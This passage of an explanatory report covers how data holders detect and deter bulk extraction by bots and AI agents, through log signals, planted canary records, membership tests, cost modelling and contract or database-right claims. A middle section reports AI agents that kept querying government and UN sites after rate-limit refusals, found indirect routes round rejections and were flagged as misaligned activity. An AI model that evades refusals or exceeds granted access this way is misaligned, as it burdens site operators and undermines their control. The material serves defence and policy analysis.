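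The model can also stay on the platform. Carter and Butchello note that experts have recommended managing access to models trained on sensitive human genomes, as holders already do for the genomes themselves. The data holder could run the model and let other researchers send it requests without giving them the weights. Users could still try to extract memorised records through their requests, so the holder would need query budgets and monitoring. It would also have to pay for computing for as long as the model was in use.

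A model trained on the virus measurements could be dangerous even if it contained no records, and differential privacy wouldn't help, because it preserves general patterns. Whoever checks the outputs would have to assess what the model can do, perhaps by assigning it to one of NTI's four levels, and release it only to people whom the holder would trust with the data. For a model at the highest level, that could mean letting no copy leave the platform.

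## Monitoring: recognising extraction in the logs and acting in time

UK Biobank learned from an outsider's email that someone was selling its data. A data holder monitors its own logs to detect copying while it is still happening.

Extraction is hard to recognise in the logs because an extractor's requests can look like anyone else's. In late 2024, bots overwhelmed the library catalogue of the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill. Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* that the bots used a common browser's user agent string and the addresses of household internet providers. Most made about 10 requests a minute for three to five minutes. When the library blocked clients that exceeded 80 requests in five minutes, and later 60, the bots soon returned at a slightly slower pace. On 4 December the catalogue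 received 648,861 requests from 22,861 addresses, an average of about 28 each, which is no more than a student might make while looking for a book.

### What to record and what to look for

Copying only becomes visible across a series of requests, so the data holder must be able to link them in the log. Each entry needs the time, the client identity, the internet address, the search terms and filters, the identifiers of the records returned, and the size of the reply. For requests sent by an agent, the entry should also identify the agent's user if the operator passes that on. Ordinary web server logs don't list which records a search returned, so the data holder may have to add that information.

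The data holder can then calculate several signals for each client, although every one of them also picks up innocent users.

| Signal | What copying looks like | Innocent use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more records in a day or month than most clients read | A researcher screening abstracts, or a whole university behind one key |
| Breadth | Records from every part of the collection, hardly any of them twice | A statistician drawing a random sample |
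| Systematic order | Consecutive record numbers, or one combination of filters after another | A librarian checking the catalogue for errors, or a web archive |
| Absence of pauses | Reading through nights and weekends at regular intervals | A script that checks for new records every hour |
| Similarity between accounts | The same timing, wording, software or means of payment | A class doing the same exercise on accounts that its university pays for |

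Breadth is harder to disguise than speed or order, because an extractor has to fetch every record it wants. Suppose the data holder divides the 10 million records into 1,000 subject areas of equal size. Someone who reads 1,500 records a month about a few composers might read from 20 areas, while a client that picks 1,500 records at random reads from about 777. An extractor with 1,000 accounts could make each one look like a specialist by giving it a single area, but each account would then end up fetching all 10,000 records in its area, and few specialists read everything in their field.

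UNC's most useful signal was how bots worked through the catalogue. Readers can narrow a search with filters such as subject and language, and the bots tried huge numbers of combinations. On 4 December, 140,104 requests used 15 or more filters, almost half as many as in all of November. The library began banning clients that used too many filters, varying the threshold between 8 and 12. Requests fell from 3.6 million in the week before the rule to 673,000 in the week after. After nearly a month, the bots evaded the rule by using fewer filters and more addresses, but outages returned when the library removed it. *Attack of the Bots! AI Harvesters and Libraries* (Dohe, 2025) describes the same pattern at the University of Maryland, where thousands of searches in a collection of musical scores, seconds apart, used different combinations of instruments.

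Comparing accounts can reveal an operation in which no single account stands out. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million replies from its model Claude and train their own models on them. That averages fewer than 700 replies per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods among the accounts it linked to DeepSeek. One network of over 20,000 accounts mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the extraction harder to detect. These claims come from Anthropic itself, and its report doesn't include how many legitimate customers its detectors flagged.

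A client's software also leaves a fingerprint, a combination of details about how it opens a connection and how its browser is set up. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents against test sites between January and May 2026, with defences including CAPTCHAs and proof of work. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from human visitors and from each other. Software meant to hide the automation often made it easier to detect. However, the human fingerprints came from the researchers' own computers, so the method might mistake readers with unusual browsers for bots. UNC had little success with patterns in request headers, a simpler kind of fingerprint, because the crawlers kept changing their headers.

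A fingerprint can show that a client is an agent but not that it is copying the collection. It is more useful for grouping accounts that run the same software, although everyone who uses a popular assistant may share its fingerprint.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of the example database's 10,000 users are extractors, and a detector catches 95% of extractors but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will raise about 105 alarms, about 100 for innocent users and about 5 for extractors. More than 95% of the alarms are therefore wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of users correctly. Catching all five extractors would barely reduce that share. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one in 2,100 innocent users.

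Requiring two signals at once reduces false alarms. If each signal had the same error rates and the errors were unrelated, the detector would flag one innocent user on average and still catch 4.5 of the 5 extractors. In practice the errors are related. A text-mining researcher who is reading the whole collection for a good reason will set off the alarms for volume, breadth and absence of pauses together.

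If one extractor instead opens 1,000 accounts, a detector with the same error rates would flag 950 of them along with 100 innocent users, so 90% of the alarms would be correct. But each account then needs to read much less, which makes it harder to catch.

If only 5 of the 105 flagged accounts are used by extractors, automatically blocking all 105 would shut out 100 legitimate users. The server could instead limit flagged accounts to 100 records a day, which is twice what an ordinary user reads but would slow an extractor taking 1,000 a day by 90%. Meanwhile, staff could ask the account holders what they are working on. At 10 minutes per case, 105 cases take 17.5 hours, so a small museum could not do this every day. An extractor can lie about its purpose, but if it is using a stolen login, a message to the real owner may expose it.

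*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that if an agent does something unusually consequential, the company running it could pause it until the user confirms the action, much as banks hold suspicious payments. Asking for confirmation would catch an agent that had misunderstood its task, but it would not stop a user who wanted to copy the data.

Automatic blocking makes more sense when a rule rarely affects people and the block expires. UNC's library first imposed two-minute bans for using too many filters, then extended them to 12 hours, with longer bans for repeat offenders. In five months it received one complaint about the rule. That probably understates the harm, since a blocked visitor may leave without complaining, and the library had exempted users on campus and on its VPN. Later it added an automatic browser check, but only for searches with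 filters and at most once a day per client. Two incidents affected legitimate users in the first four months.

### How much leaves before anyone acts

The damage also depends on how quickly the data holder responds:

records lost = extraction rate × time to response

If 1,000 identities each copy 1,000 records a day, together they copy a million records a day from the example database. The table shows how much they have copied by the time the data holder stops them.

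| Time to response | Records lost | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 1 million | 10% |
| 2 days | 2 million | 20% |
| A long weekend of 3 days | 3 million | 30% |
| 10 days | 10 million | 100% |

The response time includes the hours before the pattern becomes clear, the wait until someone reads the alarm, and the time that person needs to decide. Suppose a detector recognises all 1,000 accounts after six hours and staff need another two days to investigate. If the accounts keep reading at full speed, they will have 22.5% of the database by the end of the investigation. If the server slows each account to 100 records a day as soon as the detector recognises it, they will have 4.5%. A temporary slowdown can therefore protect more records than a faster investigation, and it does little harm if the alarm was false.

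Weinberg's survey of heritage institutions, in the collection of NYU's Engelberg Center, found that bots tend to arrive in relatively brief swarms, so staff who read an alarm the next morning may be too late to act.

The genetic testing company 23andMe took about five months to recognise that someone was copying its customers' data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the case in *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025). According to the ICO's *23andMe penalty notice*, an attacker used passwords stolen from other websites to get into the accounts of 611 UK customers. Each customer could see the profiles of up to 1,500 or 5,000 genetic relatives who had agreed to share them, depending on the subscription. This let the attacker see the profiles of 120,031 people in the UK, some perhaps through accounts in other countries.

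23andMe had several warnings. In the first half of May 2023, while copying profiles, the attacker made 183,380 failed login attempts and 9,974 successful ones. In July a program logged in to one account more than a million times in a day, and the site stopped working. Later that month the attacker tried to transfer about 400 customers' profiles to other accounts. The company investigated, reset the affected passwords and added an alert for unusual numbers of transfers. But the attacker got most of the data by opening relatives' profiles, which an alert for transfers could not detect.

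In August someone claimed to have data on 10 million customers, and 23andMe dismissed the claim as a hoax. The copying continued into September. The company began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw the data advertised on Reddit. The fine came almost two years later and could not recover the data.

### Planted marker records

Marker records, or canaries, help a data holder prove copying afterwards. The holder adds a few invented records to the collection and keeps a list of them. If one turns up in a rival's directory, the rival's data must have come from the collection, directly or through someone else's copy.

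A few markers are enough to detect a large copy. If an extractor takes a share *f* of the records at random and the collection contains *m* markers, the chance that it misses them all is (1 − *f*)^*m*. With 100 markers, someone who copies 5% of the example database has a 0.6% chance of missing them all, while someone who copies 1% has a 37% chance.

Legitimate users will also come across the markers. If the 500,000 daily reads were spread evenly over the database, users would open one of the 100 invented records about five times a day. That might be acceptable in a directory of businesses but not in a medical database, where a false record could harm a patient. The data holder can leave the markers out of search results, so only a program that requests records by number will find them. A request for one can then also trigger a live alarm, though an extractor that collects records through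 searches would not set off the alarm.

Markers can also identify which account leaked the data if each client receives slightly different ones. UK Biobank's coded participant numbers served this purpose because they differed between projects. However, two extractors who compare their copies can find and remove the differences.

Markers are harder to detect if the copied data was used to train a model, because the data holder then has to look for their effect on the model's output. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples included in their instructions, uses random characters, rare words and false statements (such as "the sun rises in the west") as markers. Random characters are distinctive, but a developer cleaning its training data could easily filter them out.

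*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hidden marker sequences that remain detectable after someone paraphrases the whole document. It claims an AUC above 0.86, where AUC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen case it should detect higher than a randomly chosen case it shouldn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the strength of the markers comes from earlier studies, so this figure is weaker evidence than a test on a newly trained model would be. For image collections, *SpectralCanary* (2026) blends a faint pattern into each picture, and the owner looks for that pattern in the images a suspect model generates.

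Canaries could also help check whether an assistant's developer trains on text that the assistant retrieves. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), an auditor opens ordinary accounts, uploads documents containing a trigger, and asks questions that make the assistant retrieve them. If the developer trains on them, a later model may respond to the trigger in a recognisable way. The method tests documents in the auditor's own accounts, so a data holder would have to adapt it to records that an assistant fetches from a database.

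### Testing whether a model was trained on the collection

Data holders who planted no markers have to look for other evidence, because developers usually don't disclose their training data. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that UK law doesn't require developers to publish which copyrighted works they used. In a survey of artists for a UK government assessment, 22% reported that developers had trained AI on their work, and 63% were unsure.

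A membership test uses a model's predictions to judge whether it was trained on a particular document. A model usually assigns a document a higher probability after training on it, but some documents are predictable anyway, so the tester needs to know what the probability would have been without that training. The best estimate comes from a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on the document.

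Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, experimented with OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and methods. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in training. They then repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. They used the institute's own model as the reference because it had otherwise seen the same data in the same order.

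For documents the model had seen once, the test had an AUC of 0.767. When Banaei and colleagues set it to flag 1% of the documents they had left out of training, it caught only 3.8% of those they had included. If someone applied it at that setting to 100,000 documents, of which the developer had used 200, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998. A refined version caught 8.8% of the included documents, while tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

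Repeated documents were much easier to recognise. The test identified 79% of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Short posts from a question-and-answer site were also easier to recognise. With a threshold set for those posts alone, the test identified 52% of them, compared with 5.5% for scientific papers. Catalogue records are also short and formulaic, so they might be easier to recognise than papers, but the experiment did not include any.

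Testing a whole collection works far better, because small differences add up. With 13 pairs of documents, the test had an 80% chance of detecting the training, with a 5% risk of a false positive. Each pair contained one document from the training data and one similar document left out of it. When the only available reference was the published model from before the final training stage, the test needed 87 pairs. Most of the evidence remained after the further training that turns the model into an assistant.

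However, the comparison documents have to be similar to those in the collection. Scientific papers that the model had never seen also became more predictable, because it had trained on other papers. This effect was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper, so a comparison with dissimilar documents could falsely suggest that a developer had used the collection.

A data holder can prepare for such a test by choosing 1,000 records at random and never releasing them. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that an earlier collection test also required unused data of the same kind. Records created later are a poor substitute because they may cover different subjects. Finding a reference model is harder because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without one collection. The model's API also may not return the probabilities they need.

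*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a test for models that make predictions from tables. The test checks whether the developer used an entire dataset, because these models learn from many datasets instead of separate examples. It is closer to the case of the example database than tests on prose are.

Someone can also manipulate a membership test. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant text online that makes a test falsely indicate that a model had trained on the author's work, and then bring a baseless lawsuit. Even a sound positive result doesn't show where the developer got the records, since the developer may have bought them from someone who copied them. Using different markers for each client could help identify the source.

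### Combining what different parties see

The data holder, the network provider that filters its traffic, and the AI developer whose agents query it each see a different part of an extraction.

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Accounts, searches and every record returned | The user's question to an agent, or requests to other sites |
| Network provider | Addresses and fingerprints across many sites | Which person is behind an agent, or why they want the records |
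| AI developer | Its users' instructions and all their agents' tool calls | Other clients' requests, or how much of a collection they have together |

A network provider can see traffic to a large share of websites. Cloudflare served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. A crawler that takes 20 pages from each of 10,000 sites may look normal to each site owner but not to a company that filters traffic for about a fifth of those sites.

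Suppose 200 accounts with an AI assistant copy the manuscript catalogue through the university's key. The data holder sees heavy use of one key across an unusually wide range of records, but 2,000 students might produce the same pattern. The developer sees 200 users giving nearly identical instructions, but they might be a class. The network provider sees the same software reading other libraries' catalogues. Each signal has an innocent explanation, but an alarm based on all three together would be much less likely to be false.

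Some organisations already share information. UNC used lists of suspicious addresses and user agents from other university libraries, and told them about its filter rule the day after introducing it. Casden and colleagues found this exchange inconsistent, because it relied on personal contacts and a chat channel that many affected libraries didn't know about. Industry partners who had seen the same behaviour helped Anthropic identify some of the accused developers, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

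In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach in which agents carry identifiers, companies monitor agents' activity as it happens, and both the companies and the services their agents use keep activity logs. An identifier could point to a particular agent and include information about its developer, user and goal. An investigator could then match a database's log with the developer's to find out who had requested the records.

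OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, but the signatures identify the company and not the user or the purpose. Developers also keep logs, which data holders can't check.

Anyone with access to fully combined logs could see far more than copying. They could connect what someone reads in a medical library with what that person asks an assistant and which other sites they visit. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. They suggest giving each party the least detail it needs, such as totals or records without names, and revealing a user's identity only when an investigator shows a compelling reason.

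For the example database, a developer could give each user a different pseudonym at each site. The data holder could then count the distinct records each user had received without learning the user's identity, and two sites could not match their users. If one pseudonym triggered an alarm, the data holder could ask the developer to check that user's instructions and say only whether they explained the access. However, an extractor who spread the work over many sites would appear as a different person at each one, and only the developer could link the pseudonyms.

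## Determined actors: what gets past the controls and what raises the cost

An extractor that reaches a limit can give up, wait, or try to get around it. Determined actors will spend money or time, or risk legal trouble, to get the collection anyway. Data holders can't stop all of them, but they can often make copying so expensive that a company would do better to buy a licence or leave the data alone.

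### Why controls fail

Controls fail for a few general reasons. The table lists what each one defeats and what still works against it.

| Reason | Controls it defeats | Controls that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Many identities | Rate limits and query budgets for each client | A cap on all outgoing data, and comparisons between accounts |
| Other people's servers used as relays | Limits and blocks on internet addresses | Limits on accounts and keys |
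| Approved insiders | Identity checks and project approval | Output checks, and a cap on each project's exports |
| Copies already in circulation | Every control on the original database | Recall of old copies, and legal claims against those who use them |
| Patience | Limits that refill, and alarms for heavy load | Query budgets that never refill |

Extra identities are often easy to get because data holders keep registration simple for honest users. Doubling the number of identities halves the time needed to make a full copy, according to the formula for copying time.

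When a request passes through another organisation's server, the data holder sees only that server's address, and blocking it may also shut out the server's other users. The organisation may not know that its server is carrying someone else's traffic. It can reduce the problem by limiting how much each user may fetch and by telling the data holder which user sent each request.

An approved insider can pass an identity check without lying. The UK Biobank exports went through the accounts of registered researchers, so stricter checks on those researchers might have made no difference.

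Once a copy is in circulation, controls on the original protect only new and changed records. If a random tenth of the records changes each year, about 73% of a three-year-old copy is still correct. A catalogue of old manuscripts changes much more slowly. A database of film revenues changes every week, so its owner can still sell current figures after someone has copied the old ones.

An extractor loses little by working slowly if the records hardly change. ToolSiphon reconstructed small collections from an agent's ordinary answers, which suggests that slow extraction also works through an intermediary server. A query budget is the best defence, but only if the data holder recognises a returning user who opens a new account.

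### Agents that kept asking

AI agents persisted in much the same way in 2026, although there is no sign that anyone wanted a copy of the data. On 17 June, agents sent 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education website. Cable and colleagues matched these requests to a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-search tasks that Google published for testing AI systems. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors for each student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18.

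The answer depends on eight figures, two for each state, so the agents sent about 25,000 requests for every figure they needed. Many agents may have been attempting the same question, since developers often repeat a task during training, but it isn't clear how many. The requests averaged 2.3 a second over the whole day, less than Read the Docs allows one automated visitor. A spokesperson said the Department had seen no impact on its services.

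More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of these combined the settings needed for that question. A tag is weak evidence because anyone can write one, but OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents targeted the Department of Education's website during training and evaluation, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, gli agenti AI hanno colpito anche siti del governo USA*. The agents also targeted the websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. OpenAI says they failed to get the data at the Department of Education and obtained only public information from the other two. Cable and colleagues also found no access to non-public data. They are less sure who was behind the requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

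The case at the United Nations lasted longer. Between 13 April and 19 June, agents looking for public economic figures scanned UNCTADstat, the statistics website of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), more than 16,000 times (more than 16,500, according to TecnoAndroid). *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes the analysis by Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent engineer who discovered the pattern. UNCTADstat refused 82 requests for exceeding its rate limit, but the scans continued. When the website rejected requests for other reasons, the agents found indirect routes to the same figures. Howard-Jones compared this to "someone, or something, that won't take 'no' for an answer", but stopped short of calling it hacking.

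The scans averaged about 240 a day, roughly as many requests as five ordinary users of the example database would make at one record per request. The rate limit refused about one in 200 scans. A lower limit might have refused more, but the agents had already shown they could continue after a refusal.

Howard-Jones considered it highly likely that OpenAI ran the agents. Some of the material they created had labels that referred to ChatGPT or began with "OAI". Of the 54 cloud-computing addresses he linked to UNCTAD-related activity on a small public wiki, 45 had also edited another wiki where OpenAI's agents had coordinated with one another. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* cautioned that nobody had confirmed the link to OpenAI. That link became much firmer when UNCTAD disclosed that OpenAI had notified it of a "rogue AI model", as Arete News' *OpenAI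 ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports. UNCTAD said the activity had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service, and it called for mandatory reporting of such incidents.

The agents' exact instructions remain unknown. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*, Howard-Jones assumes they were collecting public data automatically or being tested on their ability to find it.

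OpenAI offered the UN a briefing with the team that is reviewing its agents' activity. The review began with the most serious cases, such as agents getting past security controls or making a service unavailable. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the company is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data (50 million GB) and has introduced more safeguards. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI is extending the review to websites that received excessive numbers of queries, and expects it to take months.

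OpenAI has not verified whether its agents caused the partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*. The Wikimedia Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

A capable agent can behave like a determined actor without anyone intending it. Cable and colleagues believe that the agents at the Department of Education were being graded on whether they could retrieve specific facts. An agent graded this way gains nothing by giving up, so a refusal may only lead it to try something else. Data holders used to have some reason to infer a motive from persistence, because few people would make 16,000 attempts to get something they didn't badly want. An agent may be that persistent just to answer a single question, one that the data holder would willingly have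 answered.

When the data is public, the holder can sometimes end the traffic by making the information agents want easier to find. A downloadable table of every state's figures would have replaced 200,000 requests with one, provided the agents found it. With confidential data, the holder has to rely on the agent's developer to stop the agent, and on controls that keep working while the agent tries other ways to get the data.

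### Thousands of accounts, one customer

The best-measured case of extractors using many identities is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of doing this. The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute.

The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax date from February 2026. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June about a larger campaign. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

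| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated separately | Not stated |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Not stated |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated separately | Not stated |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |

If Moonshot had fewer than 1,000 accounts, each averaged at least 3,400 exchanges. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 each over 45 days, or about 26 a day, which a single employee could easily reach. Any daily limit low enough to stop these accounts would have been too low for ordinary customers to tolerate.

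Anthropic hasn't said how many days it took to detect any of these campaigns. Its letter about Alibaba came 49 days after the first reported exchanges, so detection took no longer than that if the campaign began on 22 April. By then, Anthropic had sent all 28.8 million replies. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

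Banning accounts one by one had little effect because the companies got access through services that resell Claude, and these services replaced each banned account with a new one. A reseller can also split the cost of its accounts among many customers, so each extractor pays less. Anthropic has responded with stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because extractors exploited these routes most often. Data holders who offer researchers higher limits or free access should expect extractors to exploit those offers too. Stricter checks then require honest students and small companies to give more evidence that they are legitimate.

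If 25,000 accounts each read 26 records a day, about half as many as an ordinary user, they could copy the whole example database in a little over two weeks. But the database has only 10,000 ordinary users, so its operator would notice 25,000 new registrations long before it noticed anything odd about one account. A small data holder can therefore watch the number of new accounts and delay full access for some of them when registrations surge. The delay would also affect legitimate newcomers, such as a class joining at the start of term.

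### What a full copy costs

An extractor with a commercial motive will stop when copying costs more than the data is worth. The cost has four main parts:

cost = identities × price of each + traffic × price per GB + labour + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose someone wants to copy the example database within a year. Copying all 20 GB through other people's connections costs $100, at $5 per GB, and a programmer's time costs $5,000. A new identity costs $1 if the data holder asks only for an email address, $20 if it also asks for a telephone number and a payment card, and $500 if an institution has to vouch for a real person. These prices are assumptions. Real prices vary by country and website, but the rows of the table would compare the same way at other prices. The table adds one control at a time and leaves out legal penalties.

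| Controls in place | Identities needed | Price of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records a day per client | 28 | $1 | $5,128 |
| Also a quota of 20,000 distinct records a year | 500 | $1 | $5,600 |
| Also a telephone number and payment card | 500 | $20 | $15,100 |
| Also monitoring that closes accounts a third of the way through their quota | 1,500 | $20 | $35,100 |
| Also an institution that vouches for each user | 1,500 | $500 | $755,100 |

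The controls add more to the extractor's costs together than separately. With only the daily limit in place, asking for a telephone number and a card would add $532. The yearly quota alone adds $472. Together they add nearly $10,000, because the quota increases the number of identities the extractor needs and the check increases the price of each. Monitoring multiplies costs in the same way, because an account that the data holder closes early has collected fewer records, so the extractor has to buy more accounts.

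Data holders have less influence over the cost of traffic. If the server delivers each record as a 200 kB web page instead of a 2 kB API reply, the extractor has to transfer 2,000 GB, which costs $10,000 instead of $100. But the data holder must also send 100 times as much data to its ordinary users, and those with slow connections wait longer. Caps on outgoing data add more time than expense, since an extractor that can wait pays little extra.

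These amounts matter only relative to the value of the copy. If the data holder sells a licence for $50,000, a company that faces the first four controls could still save about $15,000 by copying. If the holder lowered the price to $30,000, buying would be cheaper. A reasonably priced bulk file can therefore deter copying as much as another control would, and it serves honest customers instead of inconveniencing them. It won't satisfy a reseller that expects to sell the copy to several buyers and so can spend more than any one of them.

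Data holders can also reduce the value of what an extractor collects, for example by frequently updating film revenues or prices. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers, but it hasn't published evidence that they work. Value also depends on how much of the collection the extractor needs. With the first four controls, copying a tenth of the records takes 150 identities and costs about $8,000, mostly for the programmer, which a developer looking for training data may find cheap.

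The last control in the table is by far the most effective, but the data holder has to impose it on ordinary users as well as extractors. If confirming an affiliation takes each of the 10,000 ordinary users 10 minutes, they spend 1,667 hours on it, and those without an institution lose access. It would make more sense to let anyone with an email address read a few thousand records a year and require an institution's confirmation above that. The allowance would have to be low enough that buying thousands of accounts wasn't a cheap way to extract the data. At 2,000 records a year, an extractor would need 5,000 email accounts, which would cost only $5,000 at $1 each. A shared cap on all unverified accounts would prevent this, but it would carry the same risk of flooding as the cap on anonymous reading.

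Some extractors don't weigh costs in this way. No realistic price for an account would deter the state attackers that the SL5 draft is meant to withstand. For the virus measurements, a data holder should ask whether copying is possible at all, since a state or a terrorist group might want the data for reasons unrelated to its market price.

An agent trying to answer one question doesn't compare costs with benefits unless its developer has built that in, but the developer pays the bills. If the Department of Education had charged a tenth of a cent per request, the 200,000 requests would have cost $200, and someone at the company might have asked why. A person who looked up 50 records would pay 5 cents. A public body may be unwilling or legally unable to charge for public data, but it could give each developer a free allowance and charge only for requests above it. This works only if agents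 reliably identify themselves.

### What a contract adds

The expected penalty, the last part of the formula, depends on whether the data holder has a legal claim and can find someone to sue. Breach of the terms of use is the easiest claim to establish. If users agree to a ban on bulk copying when they open an account, the holder can sue for breach of contract without proving that it owns the facts in the records.

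The best-known US example is the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles to sell analyses of companies' staff. In 2022 a federal court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. If a company that copied the example database faced a 10% chance of a judgment that size, the expected penalty would be $50,000. With the first four controls in place, that would raise the expected cost of copying from $35,100 to $85,100, compared with $50,000 for a licence.

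A contract binds only those who accept it. In January 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, which sells scraped data, from collecting public information from Facebook and Instagram while logged out. A data holder that shows every record to anonymous readers may therefore have no contract to enforce. A contract also does not bind a stranger who later buys a copy of the data or a thief who uses a stolen login.

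The same weakness may affect Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's claim that the first three Chinese developers violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and resellers held many of the accounts. To win a breach-of-contract case, Anthropic might have to prove that each developer was responsible for the activity on the resellers' accounts.

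Contracts can also fail when the law overrides them. Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large bodies of material) in non-commercial research, even if a contract forbids it.

### The European database right

EU and UK law let the maker of a database forbid others to extract a substantial part of it if the maker has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. This right applies regardless of who owns the copyright in individual records. The EU's 1996 directive also covers repeated and systematic extraction of small parts that conflicts with the normal use of the database, which fairly describes copying through thousands of small requests.

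Wolters Kluwer's *Protecting University Repositories from Aggressive Web Scraping* argues for using this right at the University of Edinburgh. The university had detected scraping of its open repositories of research papers for months. Similar material in a system managed by the publisher Elsevier had not attracted the same traffic. The article attributes this difference to the technical safeguards, paywalls and contracts of commercial platforms. The comparison involves only two systems, which may differ in other ways, such as how easily crawlers find them.

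Copyright gives the university little help because the university often doesn't hold the rights to the papers, which authors commonly transfer to publishers. But the university pays to collect, describe, check and preserve the papers, and the article argues that this investment qualifies the repository for the database right. It recommends that universities state their claim on the website, ask users to accept a licence that allows reading and non-commercial research, and publish the conditions in a form that crawlers can process. Rate limits and a separate API would support the legal claim.

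The plan needs no new legislation, but a data holder who relied on it would face difficulties. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over lists of horse races, that investment in creating data doesn't count toward protection. A catalogue compiled from many libraries would therefore have a stronger claim than a laboratory's own virus measurements. In 2021 the court added that the extraction has to threaten the database maker's chance of recovering its investment. A repository that gives its papers away would have to explain what it loses. It could plausibly point to overloaded servers, but a slow crawler wouldn't overload them.

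The article argues that the exception for text and data mining leaves the database right unaffected. This is true of the UK exception, which concerns copyright, but the EU's 2019 copyright directive extends its exceptions to the database right. A company with lawful access to a database in the EU may mine it for commercial purposes unless the rights holder has reserved that use, for example with machine-readable terms on its website. An EU university therefore needs to publish its conditions in a form that crawlers can process.

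The right is also territorial. Databases that a British university has created since the start of 2021 generally qualify in the UK but not in the EU, and the reverse is true for EU universities. A university also cannot use the right to withdraw permissions that an author has already given. Creative Commons, which publishes standard open licences, clarified in May 2025 that developers may train AI on works under its most permissive attribution licence if copyright law allows it and they credit the source. Even if Edinburgh stops a crawler from copying its repository, the crawler's operator can collect many of the same papers from publishers' websites.

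### US rules on access and circumvention

The United States has no equivalent of the database right. In a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court ruled that copyright does not protect facts, however much work it took to gather them. Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but an extractor may be able to take the facts without copying the arrangement.

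Data holders have turned to laws about access, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In the hiQ case, a federal appeals court concluded in 2022 that the Act probably doesn't apply to web pages that anyone can view without a login. hiQ lost on the contract but not on this point. A data holder that puts its records behind a login gains both a contract and a stronger claim of unauthorised access, but it also turns away anonymous readers.

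AI agents are a harder case because they may enter an account with the user's permission but not the website's. The courts have yet to decide this issue in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping browser.

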